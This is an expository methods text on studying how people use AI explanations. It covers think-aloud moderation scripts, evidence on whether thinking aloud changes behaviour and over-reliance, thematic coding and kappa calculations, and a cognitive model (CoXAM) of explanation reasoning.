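The researcher needs to hear people work without an explanation to learn what it adds. Anjara and colleagues first showed the risk score alone, then added the explanation for the same patient. Zhang and Lim had people name the emotion in a clip, then showed them the AI's answer, with an explanation in some trials, and let them change their minds.

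However, asking participants for an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, so they may examine the explanation more closely than they would at work. To find out whether people read the explanation at all, the researcher should show everything at once and not mention the explanation.

If people will later have to manage without the explanation, the session should include some new cases after the explanation is removed. The moderator can then hear whether participants recall a factor, reason from a similar house or guess. Reading the factors aloud is also a form of rehearsal, so the scores of participants who do this aren't comparable with those of people who read silently.

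Another choice is whether each person sees one design or several. Zhang and Lim tested four designs: the coloured bar, recordings of the same actor expressing other emotions, those recordings with descriptions of how the voices differed (such as louder or shriller), and all of these together. Each participant did three trials, each with a randomly chosen design. This gave about ten trials per design. If each person had seen only one design, only three or four people would have seen each.

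Seeing several designs also lets people compare them. One participant said the comparison voices helped more than the text. But people carry over what they learn from one design to the next, so Zhang and Lim gave each person only one design in their later experiment. In a formative study, researchers usually learn more by showing each person several designs in a varied order, as long as they treat only the reactions to the first design as first impressions.

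Participants can also work in silence and report their thoughts afterwards. This leaves the task undisturbed, so it is the better choice if the researcher is timing people or using a secondary task. But it relies on memory. Ericsson and Simon expect people to remember a short task fairly well if the researcher asks straight away. After 20 similar houses, people will confuse one with another, and if asked how they did the task in general, they may describe how someone ought to do it. So the researcher should ask after each house, and only about that house.

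A session can combine thinking aloud during a task with questions afterwards. Anjara and colleagues point out that a heavy cognitive load can stop people talking, so participants may say least when an explanation is hardest to follow. If someone goes quiet over a difficult table, the moderator can let them finish the task and then ask what they remember thinking.

### What the moderator may say

Under Ericsson and Simon's rules, a moderator says almost nothing except "keep talking", but most practitioners don't work this way. *Talking About Thinking Aloud* (O'Brien and Wilson, 2023) cites McDonald and colleagues' survey of 207 usability practitioners, in which about 70% asked questions or otherwise intervened at least some of the time. In sessions that Hertzum and Kristoffersen observed, moderators spoke one word for every five to seven from the participant.

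Intervening can help because unprompted remarks are often too fragmentary to interpret. The nine practitioners O'Brien and Wilson interviewed also used questions to slow people down or direct them to a feature they had missed. They knew this changed behaviour, but didn't think fully realistic behaviour was achievable. One experiment that O'Brien and Wilson describe found about as many problems with interventions as without, while another found more with interventions, though mostly minor ones.

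Researchers have a particular reason to hold back questions when studying explanations. They often want to know whether people would have looked at an explanation unprompted, and any question about it draws attention to it. The mushroom study used a list of 17 questions about the slides, so it can show what people made of each explanation but not which ones they would have read on their own. A good compromise is to stay quiet during each case and save the questions for later.

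Even a prompt that sounds neutral can change the task. When participants fell silent, Bobek and colleagues asked what they were looking at. Ericsson and Simon warn that people often don't attend to where they are looking, so this question may make them start monitoring it. The script for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of doctors treating sepsis with help from AI, includes the instruction "explain to me how you are reasoning", which is a request for a Level 3 report. This is suitable for collecting doctors' justifications, but not for learning how they would normally use the display.

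The moderator also needs a rule for how long to wait. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the researcher spoke only after about 10 seconds of silence. This script applies the same rule to the house table:

| Moment | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Before the practice task | "Say whatever you're thinking as you work. You don't have to explain it to me." | "Talk me through your reasoning." |
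| The first house, without the table | "Please estimate what the AI system will predict for this house." | "Which attributes do you think matter most?" |
| The table appears | "Here is some more information about the same house. Please estimate the price again." | "Use the table to check your answer." |
| Ten seconds of silence | "Please keep talking." | "What's confusing you?" |
| The participant asks what a factor means | "Do whatever you'd do if I weren't here. I can answer questions at the end." | "It's the amount for each bathroom." |
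| The participant makes a mistake | Nothing | "Are you sure?" |
| A new house, with the table gone | "Please estimate what the AI system will predict for this house." | "Try to remember the factors." |
| After the last house | "What do you remember thinking while you worked on that one?" | "Did you use the factor for bathrooms?" |

If a participant is completely stuck, the moderator may have to help for the session to continue. The researcher should decide beforehand when the moderator will help, and mark any help in the transcript so that nobody later mistakes what follows for unaided understanding. A pilot session is a good test of these rules. Bobek and colleagues piloted their study on four people and excluded them from the final data.

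### How moderators steer people

Well-meaning moderators still influence answers, and few papers show how. One exception is *From Dyad to Triad* (Rajpura and Meena, 2026), a study of what three stroke survivors and three family caregivers in India wanted from AI explanations. The AI system was part of a rehabilitation device that reads brain signals when a patient imagines moving a hand, then helps to move the arm. Participants tried the device, watched seven two-minute videos about a patient called Sunita, and said what information would help her. These were guided discussions, not strict think-aloud sessions.

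Two of the survivors had moderate to severe aphasia, which makes it hard to speak or to understand speech, so "keep talking" would not have been enough. The moderators waited 15 to 30 seconds for answers, compared weak brain signals to poor mobile phone reception, asked what "sceptical people" might worry about, and offered choices between two options. Rajpura and Meena then went through the transcripts looking for places where the moderators had shaped the answers, and named three biases:

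- Normative bias is treating one answer as the proper one. A survivor said twice that she wanted a small report, but a moderator summed up the discussion as favouring a full one.
- Hypothesis confirmation bias is pursuing only the answers one expects. When a survivor said it was good for a machine to know his other thoughts, the moderator turned to someone else for the expected worry about privacy.
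- The presence effect is the influence of who is in the room. The moderators were doctors who had treated the participants for between six months and two years, and one question was whether to trust a doctor or the machine's score.

For the first two, they suggest that the moderator write down a minority view before summarising, and ask more about a surprising answer instead of moving on. The presence effect is harder to fix during a session. One of the doctors noticed it and told a participant, "If I wasn't here, you'd say machine." Rajpura and Meena see this as a partial correction, but it also told the participant which answer the doctor expected. It would be safer to have someone else ask that question.

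The techniques that helped people speak carry some of the same risk. Rajpura and Meena argue that offering two options revealed preferences that open questions would have missed, but they didn't compare the two methods. Someone with no preference can still pick an option, and Ericsson and Simon point out that the answer won't show that they had none. When participants need this kind of support, the moderator can ask an open question first, then offer the options, and record which of the two produced the answer.

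Caregivers sometimes answered too, and the researchers reported separately the preferences that came from the patient, those that came through the caregiver and those the two had worked out together. In any study, it helps if the moderator didn't design the explanation and has no authority over the participants.

### The closing interview and the recording

After the last case, questions can no longer affect how people do the task, so the moderator can ask for reasons and opinions. The interview should begin with what participants remember, then turn to things the moderator noticed, and finally to specific features. This is because an unprompted mention of the factor for bathrooms is better evidence that someone used it than a "yes" to a direct question, which they could give without remembering anything.

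Anjara and colleagues ended with five two-choice questions, such as whether the system was confusing, and then asked the oncologists whether they would use it and recommend it. Six of the ten couldn't see it fitting into their working day. Fixed answers are easy to count but less informative than what people say. One oncologist found the similar patients clear and easy to take in, yet "not very relevant in our daily work". Several wanted to see how different treatments would change the risk, which none of the five questions covered.

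Anjara and colleagues conclude that their think-aloud sessions, which lasted under 20 minutes each, produced more useful information than months of earlier discussions about what the system should do. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only two oncologists took part in the earlier discussions, while ten took part in the sessions and had a mock-up to react to. Showing people a design may have helped as much as having them think aloud.

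Participants can also rearrange the material. The students in the mushroom study put the slides in the order they found most useful, removed any they didn't need and suggested new ones. This records their preferences more precisely than asking a general question about improvements, though people may prefer explanations that don't help them decide.

The recording should capture the screen as well as the voice. Anjara and colleagues recorded only sound, and a remark such as "this is not correct" is hard to interpret without knowing what "this" refers to. Bobek and colleagues ran a second recorder during the student sessions in case the first failed. The researcher who led each session corrected its automatic transcript.

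Participants should speak the language they think in, if possible. Most of the oncologists were Spanish speakers thinking aloud in English. Anjara and colleagues acknowledge that this may have added to the oncologists' cognitive load and limited what they said. Rajpura and Meena ran their sessions in Hindi and analysed the Hindi transcripts, so that their interpretation didn't depend on a translation.

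The transcript should include everything the moderator says, because a prompted answer can look spontaneous without the question. Bobek and colleagues published anonymised transcripts in the original Polish, with participants' consent. The transcripts label the speaker, slide and question, so other researchers can check whether a participant made a comment unprompted or after a hint.

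## How thinking aloud can change what people do

Even a complete transcript can't show what a participant would have done in silence. A house buyer who accepts an AI system's estimate without reading the table that explains it has almost nothing to say. With a researcher waiting for them to speak, they may read the table just to have something to talk about. The researcher then records a careful discussion of an explanation that the same person would have skipped at home.

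Buçinca and colleagues suspected something like this had happened in their own research on plates of food. They ran two online experiments and then a think-aloud study, and the people who thought aloud preferred a different explanation from those who had done the same task in silence.

### A task that requires the explanation and one that doesn't

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that was correct on 75% of them. People who were given explanations saw four similar plates as examples for 12 of the photographs and a list of ingredients for the other 12. The AI made three mistakes in each set, such as mistaking apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

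In the first experiment, 183 people did the proxy task, in which they knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were equally accurate with both explanations (64%), but 62% preferred the AI that gave examples (p = .001) and 58% trusted it more (p = .04), while 61% said the explanation that listed ingredients took more thought. Someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored about 75%, so participants were either misreading the explanations or guessing some of the time.

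In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content for themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 also saw explanations of both kinds. People with no help were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Those who saw only the recommendation were right 68% of the time. Those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time (p = .02), about what they would have scored by accepting every AI recommendation.

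This time, 63% of the people who saw explanations preferred the ingredients (p = .05), and 65% trusted the AI that gave them more (p = .02). But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples and only 48% with ingredients (p = .01). So they over-relied more on the AI whose explanations they liked better. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations of each kind, so the difference is about half a plate per person. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredients.

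A designer who followed participants' preferences would have chosen examples after the first experiment and lists of ingredients after the second. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this change to effort. People doing the proxy task had to work through the explanations, so they preferred the kind that took less thought. People making real decisions could get by without reading closely, and a list of ingredients may have made the AI look competent to someone who didn't check it.

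The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the change in preference is probably not due to chance. But the task may not be the only cause, because they recruited separately for the two experiments instead of assigning people to a task at random, and the explanations in the second experiment also stated the AI's recommendation.

### The same decisions, spoken aloud

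In the think-aloud study, 11 people did the real decision task in a laboratory with both kinds of explanation, saying what they were thinking as they made each decision. They then had a short interview. If talking had made no difference, most of them should have preferred the ingredients, as the silent participants had, but that did not happen. The table shows the results and other differences between the studies.

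| | Proxy task | Real decisions | Real decisions, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw explanations | 183 | 65 | 11 |
| Who they were | Online workers | Online workers | Mostly graduate students |
| Where they took part | Online | Online | In a laboratory |
| Preferred examples | 62% | 37% | 8 of 11 |
| Trusted examples more | 58% | 35% | 9 of 11 |

Ten of the 11 also found the examples easier to understand, and several said the ingredients forced them to think more. In all these ways, they resembled the people who had done the proxy task.

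Buçinca and colleagues infer that talking about the explanations made people pay attention to them, much as the proxy task had. They first suggest that thinking aloud may itself be a kind of cognitive forcing, but later write that the study "demonstrated" an effect on how people allocate mental effort.

The study did not demonstrate this, because no one in the laboratory did the task in silence. The 11 participants were young and highly educated, and some had a background in design. They knew the researchers were recording their voices and screens. Any of these things could have changed how carefully they worked or which explanation they liked, whether or not they spoke. The interview also asked how they thought each AI had made its recommendations, which is close to the question in the proxy task and may have drawn out the same preferences. And 11 people are too few to measure a preference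 precisely.

The 11 people who thought aloud agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, which fits poorly with the inference that talking made people examine the explanations more closely. Closer examination should have helped them notice more of the AI's mistakes, especially with examples, which had helped the silent participants notice them. Many of the 11 said that mistakes were easier to spot with examples, but in some cases they agreed with a wrong recommendation because they hadn't noticed that the plate differed from the four "similar" ones. Accuracy and decision times would have been more direct evidence of extra effort than preferences, but the paper gives neither for this group.

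### Silent and speaking groups in other research

Researchers have often compared people who talk with people who don't, though in other kinds of task. The broadest evidence comes from Fox, Ericsson and Best's *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Simply thinking aloud had a correlation of −.03 with performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to make tasks take longer.

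Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this pattern, but Ericsson was testing his own theory, so independent evidence is valuable. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a game in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and did not ask another 60 to do so. On the same problems, the think-aloud group found the answer 49% of the time and the other group 53% (p = .067). The think-aloud group also took about 6% longer (125.1 seconds against 117.7, p = .008). Problems that were hard for one group were also hard for the other, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing how they searched for an answer.

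The comparison may slightly overstate how well the speakers did. Wurgaft and colleagues left out more than a fifth of the speakers' attempts because the recordings contained too little about the task, and they couldn't apply the same filter to the silent group. If people go quiet when they are stuck, the filter would have removed some of the speakers' failures.

In another experiment, thinking aloud didn't seem to make people more analytical. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, gave 201 people a test of questions with a tempting wrong answer. A typical question of this kind asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second, and the tempting answer is first. Reflecting more should improve performance on such questions, but people who thought aloud did about as well as a control group.

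These results make it less likely that talking improves people's thinking in general. They are weaker evidence on whether talking makes people read something they could have ignored. Someone playing the number game has to do the arithmetic whether or not they talk, whereas someone with an AI's recommendation can accept it and move on. Talking may make it awkward to accept an answer unread, because the person would have nothing to say. If s is the size of that awkwardness in the cost-benefit account, checking becomes worthwhile when the improvement in accuracy, multiplied by R, is greater than c(check) − s. In a study where a right answer is worth a few cents, even a small s could change what people do.

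### Time and workload in usability tests

Usability tests are closer to studies of explanations, because people choose what to read on a screen. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) compares people who talked during a task with people who worked in silence and talked afterwards. Across nine comparisons, those who talked during the task took 0.43 standard deviations longer (95% interval 0.21 to 0.64). Success rates didn't differ significantly across 16 comparisons. The silent groups' rate was about 4% higher in relative terms (interval from 6% lower to 15% higher). Individual studies have found harm, however. In *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols* (van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens), for example, people did worse with an online library catalogue when they had to talk while using it.

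Eight of Hertzum's nine time comparisons involved plain thinking aloud, but participants in many usability sessions do more than that. They know that the researcher is assessing a product, so they offer opinions and reasons that nobody asked for. This seems even more likely in a study of explanations, where participants are shown reasons on the screen. Hertzum also cites studies in which plain thinking aloud impaired performance on spatial tasks, so researchers may need to be more cautious with explanations that use maps or highlighted images than with explanations in words.

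Studies in which people explained themselves have had inconsistent results. MeasuringU, a company that researches how people use websites and software, reviewed five comparisons with silent work. In a 1990 experiment by Berry and Broadbent, people who received instructions and had to justify each action aloud solved problems in fewer steps, but talking made the work about 62% slower. In a 1992 study by Wright and Converse, people encouraged to explain themselves while managing computer files made fewer errors than a silent group and finished about 43% faster. Neither group reported a higher workload on the NASA-TLX.

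A 2009 study by Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen had the same eight people work in silence, with plain thinking aloud, and with thinking aloud that allowed explanations. Compared with silence, tasks took about 37% longer with plain thinking aloud and 85% longer when people could also explain themselves. Reported workload was generally higher with plain thinking aloud, and significantly higher with explanations. But every participant did the plain version in the first session and the other version in the second, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the difference between them. *The Impact of two different think-aloud instructions in a usability test* (Zhao, McDonald and Edwards, 2012) compared eight people who received a neutral instruction with eight who had to give explanations. It found no difference in task performance, though with groups that small it could have detected only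 a very large one.

In the food study, people's preferences changed, and there is much less evidence on how talking affects opinions. *Does Thinking Aloud Affect Task Metrics?*, by Sauro and Lewis, combined ten online studies from 2022 in which a total of 423 people were randomly assigned to talk or stay silent while they used a travel, property or restaurant website. Those who talked took about 20% longer, completed slightly fewer tasks (78% against 82%) and rated the tasks as a little harder (5.2 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale of ease, p = .037).

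The individual studies varied widely around that average. In the first study of a flight-booking task, people who talked found it easier than the silent group did (5.5 against 4.8). When Sauro and Lewis repeated the task twice with new people, those who talked found it harder, by 0.7 points and then by 0.5. Each group had only 12 to 24 people, and the flights and prices on the website had changed between studies. If opinions can reverse between two small studies that use the same method, the reversal among Buçinca and colleagues' 11 participants may not need a special explanation.

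### Over-reliance among people who think aloud

If thinking aloud works as a kind of cognitive forcing, people who do it should be fairly good at resisting wrong advice. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence. Half of its 26 participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read a biography and chose the person's profession from five options. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, without thinking aloud. They then thought aloud while judging the same 16 in a new order, with an AI system's predictions and explanations. A moderator prompted those who went quiet.

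For eight of the cases, the explanation showed weights, either as a bar chart or by highlighting words. For the other eight, it showed two similar cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was right on ten of the 16. The table shows how often participants were right.

| | Alone | With weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

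Thinking aloud didn't prevent over-reliance. When participants saw weights, they gave up the right answer in 18 of the 31 decisions where they had been right on their own and the AI was wrong. When they saw similar cases, they did so in 14 of 38.

The transcripts suggest why. Some participants rejected the AI's prediction because they had a strong hunch. One of them knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the AI. Others disagreed with how much an attribute counted, or saw that the AI had been wrong about both of the similar cases and stopped trusting it. People rarely found such an obvious warning in the weights. Several participants worked through the weights, found nothing to object to, and accepted a wrong prediction because they weren't sure of their own answer. They had engaged with the explanation, so more effort alone would not have prevented the mistake.

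Chen and colleagues warn that people might engage less with explanations when they aren't thinking aloud, especially if little is at stake, and that some of the effects they observed might then disappear. They ask readers to focus on the trends rather than the exact figures.

Participants thought aloud when they used the AI but not when they worked without it, so any effect of thinking aloud is mixed up with the effect of the AI. The comparison between weights and similar cases is safer because participants thought aloud with both, but it would still mislead if thinking aloud helped people more with one than the other. Similar cases take more reading than a bar chart of weights, so people working silently might skip them more often, and the advantage of similar cases might shrink.

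In the food study, 11 participants preferred the weights, 10 preferred the similar cases and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred the weights had been more accurate with the similar cases. So thinking aloud doesn't reliably lead people to prefer examples, and it doesn't align their preferences with their performance.

### An experiment that would settle the question

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared people who think aloud while using AI advice with people who stay silent. In the nearest recent work, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved a puzzle from Connect Four or Othello with help from an AI assistant, then solved similar puzzles without it. Those who told the assistant more of their own reasoning did better on the later puzzles (a correlation of 0.36), while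 those who asked for the solution more often did worse (−0.22). But people chose what to say, and better players may have had more reasoning to share. Sharing it could also change the assistant's replies, whereas a silent moderator gives none.

A direct test could reuse the plates of food and the real decision task. The researchers would draw everyone from the same pool and randomly assign them to talk or stay silent, and to work alone or with a moderator in the room. This would separate the effect of talking from the effect of company:

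| Group | Prediction if talking matters | Prediction if company matters |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, alone | Most prefer ingredients | Most prefer ingredients |
| Silent, with a moderator | Most prefer ingredients | Most prefer examples |
| Thinking aloud, alone | Most prefer examples | Most prefer ingredients |
| Thinking aloud, with a moderator | Most prefer examples | Most prefer examples |

If all four groups had the same preference, the original reversal probably came from the interview, chance or the kind of people who took part. A fifth group that had to give a reason for each decision would show whether explaining has a larger effect than plain thinking aloud.

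Researchers should measure more than preference. They could use eye tracking to test the central claim, that people who think aloud spend longer looking at the explanation. They could also count how many wrong recommendations people accept, to see whether the extra attention improves their decisions. They would have to allow for the time talking takes, since a longer decision isn't necessarily a more careful one.

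A study with about 60 people who think aloud and 60 who don't would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in preference as large as the one between the proxy task and the real decisions (62% against 37%). Detecting a change of ten percentage points would take about 380 people in each group. Samples of this size are feasible online, since the number game had 640 speakers. The main difficulty is that people drop out more often when they have to think aloud, as Sauro and Lewis found, so the speakers who remain could be more patient than the silent group. Asking everyone to test a microphone and agree to talk before random assignment would reduce this problem. The analysis should also keep participants who said very little.

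Someone running a small formative study can use part of this design by having participants do the first few cases in silence, with the screen recorded and some wrong recommendations included. If participants notice the wrong recommendations only once they start talking, talking may be the reason, although practice could have the same effect. The result is easier to interpret when people skip an explanation even while thinking aloud, as several did with the AI-written plans in Ghosh and colleagues' interviews, because they would probably skip it in silence too.

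## Turning transcripts into themes

Twelve half-hour think-aloud sessions produce six hours of speech, much of it in fragments like "bit more than the last one". Before researchers can say how people use an explanation, they have to decide what each fragment shows and which fragments belong together. Two researchers can decide differently, so readers need to know how they decided.

### From words to codes to themes

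The best-known procedure comes from the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who published it in 2006 and have since renamed some of its phases. Joy, Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, give the current version:

1. Familiarisation: read the transcripts several times and note anything curious.
2. Coding: attach a short label to every passage that might bear on the research question.
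3. Generating initial themes: group codes that seem to share an idea.
4. Developing and reviewing themes: go back to the transcripts and check that each theme fits them.
5. Refining, defining and naming themes: settle what each theme covers and where it stops.
6. Writing up: build an argument from the themes, with quotations to support it.

Suppose a participant is using the version of the house table with two sets of factors, in which a bathroom adds $16,000 to the price of a small house and $57,000 to that of a large one. The house has three bathrooms and 2,400 square feet, just under the limit for a small house. This invented participant says:

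> "Three bathrooms, so fifty-seven times… no, hang on, is this a big one? Twenty-four hundred. So it's sixteen. Forty-eight thousand. And then the living area… I'm not doing that in my head. The last one was about this size and it was four hundred, so… bit more."

A researcher might code it like this:

| Words | Code |
|---|---|
| "fifty-seven times… no, hang on, is this a big one?" | Starts with the wrong set, then corrects it |
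| "So it's sixteen. Forty-eight thousand." | Multiplies one attribute exactly |
| "I'm not doing that in my head." | Refuses a harder multiplication |
| "The last one was about this size… bit more." | Adjusts the price of the previous house |

These codes stay close to what the person said, which Braun and Clarke call semantic coding. A latent code adds an interpretation. "Thinks a rough answer is good enough" would be a latent code for the third passage, and it would need support from elsewhere in the session, since the person may just be bad at arithmetic.

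Suppose a second participant does the multiplications for the bathrooms and the living area, then adds "a bit for the age". A third does all four multiplications, looks at the total, and takes off $50,000 because "that seems like a lot". The three did different things, but all began with the table and finished with their own judgement. The researcher might group them under an initial theme called "the table starts the estimate but doesn't finish it".

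Researchers reviewing this theme would probably split it. The first two people stopped because of the arithmetic, so showing them the results of the multiplication might help. The third person finished the arithmetic but didn't believe the answer, and help with multiplication wouldn't change that. These are different design problems, and a single theme would have hidden one of them.

Going back like this is a normal part of the method. Joy did it in her doctoral research, which included interviews with 24 child protection social workers. She had grouped her codes early, using software that arranged them in a hierarchy, which made other connections hard to see. After a break, she recoded the data, rearranged it on large sheets of paper, and ended up with different themes.

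Braun and Clarke object to the common phrase "themes emerged" because it suggests that themes already exist in the transcript. They renamed the third phase, which they used to call "searching for themes", for the same reason. If a researcher built a theme, anyone judging the study can fairly ask what else the researcher could have built from the same passages.

### Four ways of coding

Researchers who use thematic analysis disagree about what coding is for. Grounded theory is a separate tradition whose coding techniques many researchers borrow. It is meant to build a theory of some process from the data, through constant comparison of each new passage with earlier ones.

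| Approach | How people code | What they end up with | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Openly, changing codes as their understanding changes | Themes that each express one shared meaning | They reject it as a test of quality |
| Codebook | With a structured list of codes, which may grow | Themes drafted mostly early, often summaries of topics | They don't usually measure it |
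| Coding reliability | Independently, with a fixed list | Themes set early, typically summaries of topics | It is the main test of quality |
| Grounded theory | Openly at first, then by linking and merging codes | Categories that fit together into a theory | Practice varies |

A list of codes is useful for comparing groups. In the mushroom study, Bobek and colleagues compared how often each code appeared among computing students, other students and mushroom experts. Computing students more often called a display unreadable, while the other students commented more on colours and showed more tiredness and nervousness. But the researchers coded both 40 transcripts and 26 sets of notes that moderators wrote afterwards, so they may have counted the same remark twice.

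Many papers mix these approaches without saying why. In *Towards good practice in thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke reviewed 20 papers, all published in a journal of transgender health, that cited their work. Several used the reflexive method and then added a codebook or a measure of agreement. Braun and Clarke consider this incoherent because the additions assume that a passage has one correct code, contrary to the reflexive method.

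### Measuring agreement between coders

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of passages on which they agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each used the code just as often but at random. Suppose that two people read 100 passages and decide whether each of two codes applies:

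| | "Adjusts the previous price" | "Starts with the wrong set" |
|---|---|---|
| Both apply the code | 30 | 1 |
| Only the first coder does | 12 | 4 |
| Only the second coder does | 8 | 3 |
| Neither does | 50 | 92 |
| Agreement (pₒ) | 80% | 93% |
| Agreement expected by chance (pₑ) | 52% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.19 |

For the first code, one coder says yes to 42 passages and the other to 38. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.42 × 0.38 of the passages and both say no to 0.58 × 0.62, so their expected chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. By a common convention, a kappa above about 0.6 counts as substantial agreement.

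The coders agree more often about the second code, but its kappa is much lower because two people who nearly always say no will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare codes, is 0.92 for the same column. Both figures are correct, but the counts are more informative. At least one coder saw the mistake in eight passages, and both saw it in only one of them. The coders need a clearer definition before a designer can learn how often people start with the wrong set.

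Whether to measure agreement between coders depends on the claim. If a paper reports that nine of 12 people gave up on the arithmetic, another coder should count roughly nine from the same recordings, and kappa is a reasonable check. A high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right, since two people trained on the same codebook can misread a remark in the same way.

Other claims are interpretations, for example that loan officers treat an explanation as a criticism of their judgement. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke argue that it makes no sense to check such claims by measuring agreement between coders, because the researcher's own knowledge and position made the interpretation possible. A second coder who has never worked in a bank may miss this reaction. This is a good argument against using kappa in reflexive work, but the researcher still has to show enough of the transcripts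 for a reader to be able to disagree.

### Finding strategies in 24 transcripts

Bin Rawshan and colleagues held half-hour think-aloud sessions with 24 undergraduates to learn how people reason with weights and rules. They needed this to build CoXAM, their computer model of that reasoning. Each student worked with either wines or mushrooms and used both a table of weights and a decision tree, in random order. The researchers labelled the two possible outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that students couldn't rely on what they already knew about poisonous mushrooms.

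With each explanation, a student made ten predictions, first without the explanation and then with it, and saw the AI system's answer each time. They then tried to edit ten cases to change the system's output, again first without the explanation and then with it.

The first two authors coded the transcripts with techniques from grounded theory. They began with open coding, using the students' own words as labels, such as "changing the bottom attribute". They then looked for relationships among the codes and organised them into strategies (axial coding), and merged strategies that were alike (selective coding). A senior author reviewed the result. They settled differences through repeated rounds of this work rather than by calculating agreement. The paper counts seven strategies:

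| Task | Explanation | Strategy | What one student did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Weights | Approximate calculation | Added up rough contributions from height, width and the adjustment |
| Predict the output | Weights | Judging by sign and size | Saw that width was very high, remembered that its factor was negative, and chose Type 1 |
| Predict the output | Rules | Tracing the tree | Compared alcohol with 11, then vinegar taint with 0.56, then sulphates with 0.5 |
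| Change the output | Weights | Calculating backwards | Needed the total to fall by 290, divided by height's factor of 90, and cut height by 4 |
| Change the output | Weights | Pushing an influential attribute | Planned to change width until the prediction seemed likely to flip |
| Change the output | Rules | Crossing a threshold | Lowered sulphates below the 0.5 at the bottom of the tree |
| Change the output | Either | Repeating an earlier change | Changed sulphates in the same way as last time |

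The strategies help explain why students made some mistakes, which accuracy scores can't show. One student traced the tree from memory and compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Another found the arithmetic too hard to finish when the total was close to zero, where a small error changes the answer. Repeating an earlier change takes almost no effort, but a change that worked for one wine may not work for the next.

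By Braun and Clarke's standards, these are closer to codes than to themes, since each describes one procedure and little of what the explanations meant to the students. Describing procedures suits the purpose, because a computer can carry them out.

The evidence for the individual strategies is uneven. The paper reports that "some participants" used a strategy, but not how many. It quotes 11 of the 24 students, and quotes only one student for each of two variants, pushing an influential attribute and crossing the threshold at the top of the tree. The researchers also asked students to share their reasoning and partly guided them through the tasks, so some of the transcripts are likely to contain what Ericsson and Simon call Level 3 reports, in which people work out an explanation for the listener. For example, a student who glanced at the bars and guessed might well have described a method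 they hadn't used.

### From strategies to a model

In CoXAM, each strategy for predicting the output becomes a formula for how strongly the evidence favours one answer. For approximate calculation, the strength is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts:

e = |Σwx| ÷ Σ|wx|

If three attributes contribute +30, +20 and −10, the total is 40 and the sizes add up to 60, so e is 0.67. If they contribute +30, −25 and −10, the total is only −5 and e is 0.08. CoXAM turns this into a choice with a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in which evidence builds up until the person commits to an answer. The chance of choosing the answer that the total favours is

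1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2as ÷ n²))

where s is the strength just calculated, a is the person's effort and n is the noise in their thinking (the other e is the usual mathematical constant). With effort and noise both set to 1, the person would give the favoured answer 79% of the time in the clear case and 54% in the close one. This matches the student who struggled with totals near zero.

Judging by sign and size works the same way, except that vague mental weights replace the factors on the screen. These weights start at +1 or −1, so only the direction counts at first, and shift as the person sees the AI system's answers. For tracing a tree, the strength is the sum of the distances between each value and its threshold. This is less convincing because a long path adds up more distances than a short one, so the formula makes people surer of themselves in deeper trees. It also lets a large margin at one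 branch make up for a small one at another, although a real person who takes one wrong turn ends up in the wrong place.

The model then chooses a strategy by scoring each one on its chance of a right answer, minus a penalty for each second it takes. This is a version of the cost-benefit account of checking explanations. If the penalty is one percentage point per second, a strategy that takes two seconds longer has to be right two percentage points more often to score as well. CoXAM assumes that reading a number takes one second and a calculation takes two. The researchers trained a small neural network on other datasets to learn which strategy scores highest.

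### Testing the model on 340 people

The 340 people who predicted labels for wines and mushrooms also provided the data for testing CoXAM. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited them online and excluded another 300 who failed a comprehension check. Each person made 40 predictions and tried to change the output in 40 cases, with weights, rules or a random mixture of the two.

Neither weights nor rules were better overall. When the explanation was hidden, people who had learned weights predicted the wine system more accurately than those who had learned rules (72.3% against 63.9%, p < .005). When the explanation was visible, rules were better for mushrooms. Changing the output was much harder. On wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules (p < .001), and on mushrooms there was no significant difference. The researchers suggest that weights suit wine because the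 relationship between its attributes and the prediction is closer to linear.

These results about people don't depend on the model, but how well the model explains them is less clear. CoXAM's average accuracy in each condition was close to people's, but averages can match even when a model predicts individuals poorly. According to the published fit figures, CoXAM gave the answers people chose a typical probability of 58% to 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

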